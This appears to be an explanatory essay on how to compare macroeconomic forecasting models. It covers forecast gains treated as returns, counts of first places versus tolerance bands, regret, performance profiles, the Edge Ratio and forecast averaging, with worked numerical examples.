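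The lags are probably the cause. The autoregression's forecast for the first quarter of 2022 used GDP growth from the second quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021, which included a record fall and a record rebound. The benchmark's inputs therefore still included 2020, even though that year was excluded from the scored dates. The gains also look concentrated in very few quarters, since the random forest's RMSE was 35 per cent lower than the autoregression's but its mean absolute error was only 6 per cent lower.

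### Treating forecast gains as returns

Two models can have the same R² even if one makes small, regular gains and the other makes a single large one. In the companion paper on risk and return, Goulet Coulombe measures this difference by treating the loss differential r in each of T periods as the return on an investment, then using three measures from finance to describe how risky the gains were.

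The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by its standard deviation:

**Sharpe = average of r / standard deviation of r**

The Sortino ratio counts only the periods in which the model lost to the benchmark:

**Sortino = average of r / √(average of min(r, 0)²)**

The maximum drawdown is the largest fall in cumulative gains from an earlier peak:

**maximum drawdown = largest value of (highest cumulative gain so far − current cumulative gain)**

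This is the deepest drop in Welch and Goyal's plot, counting the starting point of zero as a possible peak.

The four-quarter inflation example from the first section had loss differentials of 0.75, −1.25, 3.75 and −0.25. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 2.16, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.35. The two losing quarters give a Sortino denominator of 0.64 and a Sortino ratio of 1.18. The cumulative gains are 0.75, −0.50, 3.25 and 3.00, so the maximum drawdown is 1.25, from quarter 1 to quarter 2. If the two losing quarters had been consecutive, the drawdown would have been 1.50, but the R², Sharpe ratio and Sortino ratio would not have changed.

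If the loss differentials are uncorrelated over time, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is the Sharpe ratio times √T. In the example this is 2 × 0.35, or 0.69, the same as the corrected statistic in the previous section. If the differentials are positively correlated, the statistic is closer to zero because the long-run variance it uses is larger. Goulet Coulombe sees this as a useful penalty, since several poor forecasts in a row can harm policy more than the same losses scattered over time.

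The formula also implies that if r is zero in every period except one, the Sharpe ratio is exactly 1/√T and the test statistic is exactly 1, however large the gain in that period. For GDP four quarters ahead after the pandemic, the eight models with an R² of 0.43 to 0.72 had test statistics between 0.82 and 1.03, which is what a single quarter with a very large autoregression error would produce.

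The next table gives some of the results for 2007–2019.

| Target | Forecast | R² | Test statistic | Sharpe | Sortino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 quarter | Kernel ridge regression | 0.29 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 2.85 |
| GDP, 1 quarter | Neural network | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| GDP, 1 quarter | Survey median | 0.19 | 1.56 | 0.47 | 1.80 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | TabPFN | 0.48 | 1.72 | 0.72 | 6.14 |
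| Unemployment, 4 quarters | Random forest | 0.20 | 2.83 | 1.10 | 4.82 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | Neural network | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | Survey median | 0.16 | 3.58 | 0.92 | 2.16 |

For GDP, kernel ridge regression had a much higher R² than the survey but a slightly lower test statistic, because its gains varied more from quarter to quarter. Its Sortino ratio was also higher than the survey's, which means much of that variation came from large gains rather than losses. None of the three GDP forecasts was significantly better than the autoregression at the 5 per cent level. For unemployment, the random forest, the neural network and the survey had similar R² values. The gains of the random forest and the survey were significant, but the neural network's varied too much to be.

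The published Sharpe ratios seem to be annualised, which doubles them for quarterly data. Halving 0.44 and 0.47 and then multiplying by √51 gives 1.57 and 1.68, close to the reported test statistics of 1.41 and 1.56. Without the halving, the results would be above 3. Annualising does not affect comparisons between models.

A forecaster who cares more about losses than gains might reasonably prefer to train the models on an asymmetric loss instead of squared error. Goulet Coulombe accepts that this would be more coherent, but uses squared error because most macroeconomists do, and measures how stable the gains are under it.

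Goulet Coulombe also cautions that the ratios for the later samples of 13 to 17 quarters are suggestive evidence about one period, not precise estimates. At two and four quarters ahead, overlapping forecast periods weaken the evidence further. The Sharpe and Sortino ratios don't account for this, so the paper reports the correlation between successive loss differentials alongside them.

With 13 independent forecasts and a correlation of 0.9 between two equally accurate models' errors, the formula from the previous section gives a standard error of 0.24 for the gap in R². Even the fall in LGB+'s R² for unemployment one quarter ahead, from 0.55 before the pandemic to −0.94 afterwards, is uncertain. Neither the early success nor the later failure was significant at the 5 per cent level, with test statistics of 1.86 and −0.80.

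## Counting only first places, or everyone close to the best

Goulet Coulombe's comparison of LGB+ with its rivals gives most models 18 scores in each test period, one for each of six variables at each of three horizons. One way to rank the models is to average their scores, but many readers instead count how often each model has the best score, which authors often print in bold.

Let best(c) be the highest out-of-sample R² that any model reached in cell c. A model's regret in that cell is

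**regret = best(c) − the model's R² in cell c**

In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight, so the winner of a cell has zero regret. The tolerance-band ranking counts the cells in which a model's regret is at most a chosen width, δ. The zero-tolerance ranking is the special case δ = 0, which counts only the cells in which the model's regret is zero.

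This invented example compares three models in six cells. The R² values are in per cent, and the band is one percentage point wide.

| Model | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | First places | Within 1 point | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 | 10 | 5 | −4 | −6 | 4 | 4 | 7.8 |
| B | 29 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9.7 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6.3 |

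A has the most first places. The band count also includes models close to the best, and B is never more than a point behind and has the highest average. A forecaster who only needs the variable in cell 1 should use A, but one who has to use a single model for all six cells would do better with B.

The count of first places doesn't show that A won four cells by one point each and lost the other two by eight and nine, and the band count doesn't show that B never won a cell. Neither count would change if A had scored −400 in the two cells it lost.

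### Eight models in 18 cells

The table below applies both counts to Goulet Coulombe's results for 2007–2019. The published figures are RMSEs relative to an autoregression, so each R² is 1 minus the square of the published figure. Models that tie for best to two decimal places each get a first place.

| Model | First places | Within 0.05 | Within 0.10 | Within 0.20 | Average regret | Largest regret |
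|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 0.31 | 1.24 |
| TabPFN | 5 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Survey median (15 cells) | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 3 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| LGB+ | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Alternating LGB+ | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Neural network | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

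Kernel ridge regression ties for the most first places and is within 0.05 of the best R² more often than any other method. It also has the highest average regret, because its R² for unemployment was −0.66, −0.74 and −0.69 at the three horizons. A forecaster who chose it based on either count and used it for unemployment would have had squared errors about 70 per cent larger than the autoregression's.

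The same problem is more extreme in the results after the pandemic. Kernel ridge regression again took five first places and came within 0.05 of the best in seven cells, but its R² for unemployment was −8.7, −5.6 and −3.0. The matching totals also make the results look more stable than they were, since only three of the 18 cells had the same winner in both periods.

Five of the 18 cells in the table are ties for first place at two decimals, so the number of first places depends on how ties are counted. If tied models share the credit equally, kernel ridge regression, TabPFN and the survey have 3.5 first places each. Unrounded figures could also put the neural network inside the 0.05 band for inflation one quarter ahead, where its regret is 0.0525.

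The survey has no forecasts of the interest rate gap, so it covers only 15 cells. It came within 0.05 of the best in 40 per cent of them, and kernel ridge regression did so in 39 per cent of its 18 cells. In the 15 cells that all the models share, the survey came within 0.05 of the best in 6, kernel ridge regression in 5 and TabPFN in 4. Each of the three came first in 4 cells.

In one cell, housing starts two quarters ahead, every model forecast worse than the autoregression. Kernel ridge regression and TabPFN share first place there with an R² of −0.04. If the autoregression counts as a competitor, it ranks first in that cell, and the two models are left with four first places each, the same number as the survey. The number of other models within 0.05 of the best there falls from seven to two. A ranking should therefore include the benchmark as a competitor with an R² of zero in every cell.

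The cells are also not independent. Three of the survey's four first places are for inflation at one, two and four quarters ahead, so counting first places probably counts one advantage three times. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) avoided reusing a dataset at several horizons in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, because such tasks are correlated and add little information.

Shchur and colleagues rank models partly by average win rate, the probability that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counting as half a win. Unlike a count of first places, this gives credit for finishing second. In the invented example, the win rates are 67 per cent for A, 50 per cent for B and 33 per cent for C, so A still comes first. Shchur and colleagues point out that a win rate does not reflect the size of the gaps and changes when someone adds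 a model. They also report a skill score built on the geometric mean of each model's error ratios.

### Similar models split the first places

Suppose model X beats model Y in six cells out of ten. A researcher then adds a second version of X that differs only in its random starting values. Each version of X is best in about three of the six cells, so Y, with four, now has the most first places. If every model within a small tolerance of the best gets credit, both versions of X get credit for all six cells and Y gets credit for four.

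This happened in the LGB+ comparison, which includes two variants of the same method. LGB+ won three cells and the alternating variant won two. Without LGB+ in the table, the alternating variant would also have won both short-horizon unemployment cells and housing starts one quarter ahead. Its forecasts would be the same, but it would have five first places, level with kernel ridge regression and TabPFN.

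A tolerance band reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the band is measured from the best score in the cell, which may come from a single model. For housing starts one quarter ahead, LGB+ had an R² of 0.06 and the alternating variant had 0. Without LGB+, the best score falls to 0, and the random forest and the survey, both at −0.04, are within 0.05 of it. Removing LGB+ also raises the number of cells in which the alternating variant is within 0.05 of the best score from four to six.

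### Ties do not form groups

If two models within 0.05 of each other count as tied, it is tempting to sort all the models into groups of equals. This does not work. For the interest rate gap two quarters ahead, the scores before the pandemic were

- TabPFN and alternating LGB+: 0.21
- kernel ridge regression: 0.17
- random forest: 0.14
- neural network: 0.10

Closeness is not transitive. Each step down this list is less than 0.04, so every model ties with its neighbours, but the top and bottom models are 0.11 apart and do not tie.

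The tolerance-band ranking avoids the contradiction by comparing every model only with the best, but its cutoff has to fall somewhere in the chain. Kernel ridge regression is inside the band and the random forest is outside it, even though the two are as close to each other as kernel ridge regression is to the leaders. The cutoff therefore doesn't mean that the random forest is clearly worse than kernel ridge regression.

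### What a band of 0.05 means in different cells

A fixed band is strict in some cells and lax in others. *The Big Macro Nowcasting Ranking*, an online comparison, scores 85 model specifications for US GDP growth on 219 monthly forecast origins from 2003 to early 2021. It reports RMSE relative to an autoregression with one lag, for the current quarter and each of the next four. For the current quarter, the best specification has an R² of 0.50, and three of the 85 are within 0.05 of it. Four quarters ahead, the best R² is 0.016 and 73 of the 85 are within 0.05 of it, including the autoregression itself, so being near the best at that horizon barely distinguishes one model from another.

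Counting first places is no more informative there. A different specification wins at each of the five horizons. The elastic net that wins two quarters ahead ranks 60th on the page's average of relative RMSE across horizons. The overall leader, an average of many linear regressions fitted to resampled data, wins at no horizon, but its regret never exceeds 0.054.

The units of the band matter as well. A researcher can set a band of 0.05 in R², 5 per cent in MSE or 5 per cent in RMSE, and these are three different rules. If a model's MSE is a proportion ε above the best model's, its regret is

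**regret = ε × (1 − best R²)**

An RMSE 5 per cent above the best means an MSE 10.25 per cent above it. The table shows how the rules compare.

| Best R² in the cell | Extra MSE allowed by a band of 0.05 in R² | Regret allowed by 5% in MSE | Regret allowed by 5% in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25% | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.050 | 0.103 |
| −0.50 | 3.3% | 0.075 | 0.154 |

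When the best R² is high, a band in R² allows much larger proportional differences in error than a band in MSE does. In the pre-pandemic LGB+ results, switching the band from 0.05 in R² to 5 per cent in RMSE raises the alternating variant's count from four cells to seven, tying it with kernel ridge regression.

A band in R² also depends on the benchmark, while the count of first places does not, provided the benchmark is not itself a competitor. A weak benchmark shrinks every gap, so more models fall within the band. The faulty factor model in the macroforecast replication shrank a lead of 0.10 to 0.04, which turned a clear second place into a tie under a band of 0.05. A band in MSE or RMSE relative to the best model does not depend on the benchmark, because the benchmark cancels out.

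A proportional band still admits very different numbers of models. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of neural networks on 11 datasets, using 19 designs, ten random starting points and several training settings. They kept every network whose error on validation data was within 5 per cent of the best. They measured error with the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a model's average absolute error by that of a simple seasonal no-change forecast, rather than with R². They chose a proportional band because the best achievable error differed so much between datasets that a single absolute band would have admitted sets of models of very different quality.

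| Series | Forecasts up to | Networks trained | Within 5% of the best | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 3 months | 3,240 | 1 | 0.03% |
| US industrial production | 3 months | 3,240 | 13 | 0.4% |
| US consumer prices | 3 months | 3,240 | 128 | 4% |
| Australian dollar exchange rate | 5 working days | 4,320 | 1,435 | 33% |

For unemployment, only the best network fell within the 5 per cent band, so a ranking with that tolerance would be the same as one with none. For the exchange rate, a third of all the networks fell within it. The difference probably reflects how predictable the series are. Exchange rates over a few days are close to a random walk, so most reasonable networks produce similar errors. The average network's error was about 20 per cent higher than the best network's for the Australian dollar and about 50 per cent higher for industrial production.

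The best score among 3,240 networks on one validation sample is also likely to be partly luck, so a band around it will exclude some networks that are just as good.

### Plotting every width at once

Since no single width suits every table, a researcher can plot, for each model, the share of cells in which its regret is at most δ, as δ increases from zero. Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced such plots, called performance profiles, in 2002 to compare optimisation software. They used the ratio of each program's computing time to the fastest program's, so the equivalent for forecasts is to count a model as close when its MSE is within a given percentage of the lowest.

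The height of a model's line at δ = 0 is its share of first places, and the line reaches 100 per cent when δ equals the model's largest regret. In the invented example, A's line starts at 67 per cent and stays there until δ reaches eight points. B's line starts at zero and jumps to 100 per cent when δ reaches one point. C's line starts at 33 per cent and does not reach 100 per cent until δ is ten points, when all three lines are level.

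Dividing each count in the table of eight models by the number of cells in which the model competed gives four points on such a plot. Kernel ridge regression and TabPFN share the lead up to a width of about 0.02. The survey, on its 15 cells, then leads until about 0.15, and the random forest leads alone from about 0.17 onwards. The random forest is also the first to reach 100 per cent, at 0.40. Kernel ridge regression covers 15 of its 18 cells at 0.35 but needs a width of 1.24 to cover the last three, the unemployment cells. The plot would show which model wins most often, which is usually close and which fails badly.

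*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) summarises its results by the right-hand end of the profile, which is each method's largest error ratio. The researchers compared TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google trained in advance on many series, with standard statistical methods on 7,200 simulated series from 36 scenarios. In each scenario, they divided every method's error by the best method's. The largest ratio for TimesFM-3 was 1.31, while every statistical method reached 2.2 or more in at least one scenario. A count of wins would not show this difference, and an average might not either. On some seasonal series, the best statistical method was 21 to 24 per cent more accurate than TimesFM-3.

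A worst case depends heavily on which scenarios the researcher includes. The largest failures came from series with only two years of monthly data, too little for the statistical methods to estimate a seasonal pattern. Leaving those scenarios out lowered the worst ratio for automatic ARIMA, one of the statistical methods, to 1.62. At forecast horizons of 25 to 48 months, TimesFM-3 lost much of its advantage. Ebrahim and colleagues defined both the worst ratio and the win counts after seeing the data, not in their registered protocol.

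Performance profiles still depend on the set of models, because regret is the gap to the best model in each cell. If LGB+ leaves the comparison, the other models' regret falls in the cells that LGB+ won, so their lines move up.

### Letting sampling error set the width

A band can also be based on the size of gap that chance alone would produce. For two equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for the standard error of the gap gives about 0.12 × (1 − R²) over the 51 quarters from 2007 to 2019. When the best R² in a cell is near zero, two standard errors are about 0.24, rising to about 0.40 at four quarters ahead because the targets overlap. A band of 0.05 is less than half a standard error in either case, so many models outside it are statistically indistinguishable from the winner.

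The standard error is smaller where R² is high. For unemployment one quarter ahead, LGB+ had an R² of 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.055. The random forest's regret of 0.29 there is more than five standard errors, while its regret of 0.10 for housing starts one quarter ahead is less than one standard error. The model confidence set applies the same logic, using a formal test to identify the models that are statistically indistinguishable from the best.

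These bands deal with uncertainty within a cell. A related method asks whether the ranking across cells is itself distinguishable from chance. It ranks the models in each cell, averages each model's ranks, and treats models as tied if their average ranks differ by less than a critical amount. With k models and N independent cells, a standard formula for that amount is

**critical gap = q × √(k(k+1) / (6N))**

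Here q depends on k and on the significance level, and is about 2.95 for seven models at 5 per cent.

Without the survey, which has missing cells, the average ranks of the other seven models in the pre-pandemic results run from 3.4 for the random forest and 3.5 for TabPFN to 4.6 for ordinary boosted trees. Kernel ridge regression averages 4.0, the rank expected by chance. The largest difference, 1.2, is below the critical gap of 2.1 for 18 cells, so the ranks give no good evidence that any of the seven models is better than another across these cells. The true critical gap is even larger because the cells are not independent.

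With thousands of series, tests can detect much smaller differences. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) applied a test of this type, multiple comparisons with the best, to 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. For seven methods and that many independent series, the formula gives a critical gap of 0.08 ranks. A difference that small can be statistically significant and still make no practical difference to a user, so a band based on sampling error serves a different purpose from one based on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up.

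### Average and worst regret

Unlike either count, average regret reflects how far a model falls behind when it is outside the band. In the invented example, it is 1.0 point for B, 2.8 for A and 4.3 for C.

The best score in each cell is the same for every model, so when all models cover the same cells,

**average regret = average of the best scores − the model's average R²**

When no cells are missing, average regret therefore ranks models in the same order as average R². It is more useful when some are missing. In the pre-pandemic results, the survey's average R² over its 15 cells is 0.057, slightly above TabPFN's 0.051 over 18. But the three cells missing from the survey were harder to forecast, with the best R² averaging 0.13, compared with 0.25 in the other 15. Average regret adjusts for this and puts TabPFN ahead, with a regret of 0.18 against the survey's 0.19.

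A cautious forecaster might instead choose the model whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. This rule selects B in the invented example and the random forest among the eight models. The random forest also has the lowest average regret, although it ranked first in only three cells. Much of its advantage comes from avoiding the large failures that several other models had on unemployment and the interest rate gap.

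### The Edge Ratio

Goulet Coulombe proposes a measure that rewards a model for being better than all the alternatives, by a margin. The Edge Ratio compares each model with the best of the others, excluding the model itself. The gap is an edge win if the model is ahead and an edge regret if it is behind. With M models,

**Edge Ratio = (sum of edge wins / sum of edge regrets) × (M − 1)**

If all M models are equally good, each one beats the rest about one time in M, so its wins add up to roughly 1/(M − 1) of its regrets. Multiplying the ratio of wins to regrets by M − 1 makes its expected value about 1.

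In the invented example, A's wins add up to 4 points and its regrets to 17, for a ratio of 4/17 × 2 = 0.47. C's ratio is 2/26 × 2 = 0.15. B never finishes first, so its ratio is zero, although it has the highest average R² and the lowest regret. Goulet Coulombe notes that a model that always comes second gets zero by design, because a user could have got nearly the same gains from the other models. This makes the Edge Ratio a reasonable guide to which models are worth adding to an existing set, but a bad way to choose a single model.

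The Edge Ratio can also be calculated over individual quarters instead of cells, and it ranks forecasts differently from R². For GDP growth one quarter ahead in 2007–2019, kernel ridge regression had the highest R², 0.29, but an extremely small Edge Ratio, because it was often close to the best forecast but seldom the best. A factor model that was less accurate for most of the period had an Edge Ratio of 0.85, because in a few quarters it picked up something that the others missed. The survey's ratio was 0.08 one quarter ahead and 1.10 four quarters ahead, consistent with the idea that professional judgement adds more at longer horizons.

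Goulet Coulombe also calculated the ratio across cells, for forecasts of five US variables at two horizons in two test periods. A specialised neural network cut RMSE by 11.8 per cent on average relative to an autoregression, and BART cut it by 10.6 per cent. They had the same Sortino ratio, meaning their gains were equally large relative to their failures. The network's Edge Ratio was 1.97 and BART's was 0.81, so the network's lead came from larger margins in the cells it won. This is one of the few macroeconomic comparisons to report both an average gain and a measure of first places.

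In the M4 competition, the two kinds of measure disagree more. Across 48,000 monthly series, entry 237 reduced the main error measure by 9.5 per cent relative to a simple seasonal benchmark, compared with 7.0 per cent for a standard ARIMA model. But entry 237 had an Edge Ratio of 0.04, while ARIMA's was 0.39. Other competitors probably made forecasts similar to entry 237's, so it rarely had a lead of its own.

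This sensitivity to similar models is the Edge Ratio's main weakness. Goulet Coulombe argues that adding near-duplicates leaves the best available forecast largely unchanged and that the factor M − 1 accounts for the larger set. That is true for the other models but not for the duplicated one, which now has to beat its duplicate. Calculated from R² over the 18 pre-pandemic cells, the alternating LGB+ has an Edge Ratio of 0.40, which rises to 0.96 if LGB+ is removed from the set. Near-duplicates also distort a count of first places, but there they at least share the wins, whereas the Edge Ratio can be close to zero for both.

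### Using the models that are close

A forecaster who knows which models are nearly as accurate as the best can choose among them for other reasons, such as cost or ease of explanation. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, choose by how realistic the forecasts look. They prove that when the future is not fully predictable, the forecasts with the lowest MSE always vary less than the outcomes. In an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8, for example, the standard deviation of the best forecast four periods ahead is 41 per cent of the outcome's.

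On nine real datasets, Green and colleagues considered models with an MSE up to 5 per cent above the lowest and looked for those whose forecasts had a distribution closest to that of the outcomes. The median improvement in the match was 17.3 per cent. They recommend keeping MSE as the main constraint and using the second criterion only among models that are close. Accepting a higher MSE for a better match doesn't help a user whose losses are quadratic, but it might help one who needs plausible paths for a stress test.

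Models that tie on accuracy can also make quite different forecasts. In the study of neural networks, 173 networks came within 5 per cent of the best at forecasting the price of Bitcoin. At one forecast origin, 75 of them predicted a rise over the following week and 98 predicted a fall. For the US macroeconomic series, Albini and colleagues found that near-best networks disagreed about the direction of change in up to 47 per cent of forecasts. That figure includes every forecast on which even one network differed from the rest, so it overstates the typical disagreement.

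One response to such disagreement is to average the close models instead of choosing one. Stock and Watson, in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, tested several ways of doing this on 215 monthly US series, with 49 forecasting methods at horizons of one, six and 12 months. They weighted each method in proportion to (1/MSE)^ω, using its MSE up to the forecast origin. With ω = 0, all methods count equally, and a larger ω gives more weight to those with lower past MSEs. They also tried giving all the weight to the method with the lowest MSE so far, which is equivalent to setting the tolerance to zero.

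Suppose three methods have past MSEs of 0.90, 0.91 and 1.10. With ω = 1, their weights are 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. With ω = 5, they are 0.43, 0.41 and 0.16, so the two close methods have similar weights and the poor one has much less. Giving all the weight to the first method would exclude the second because of a difference of 0.01 that the next few forecasts could easily reverse.
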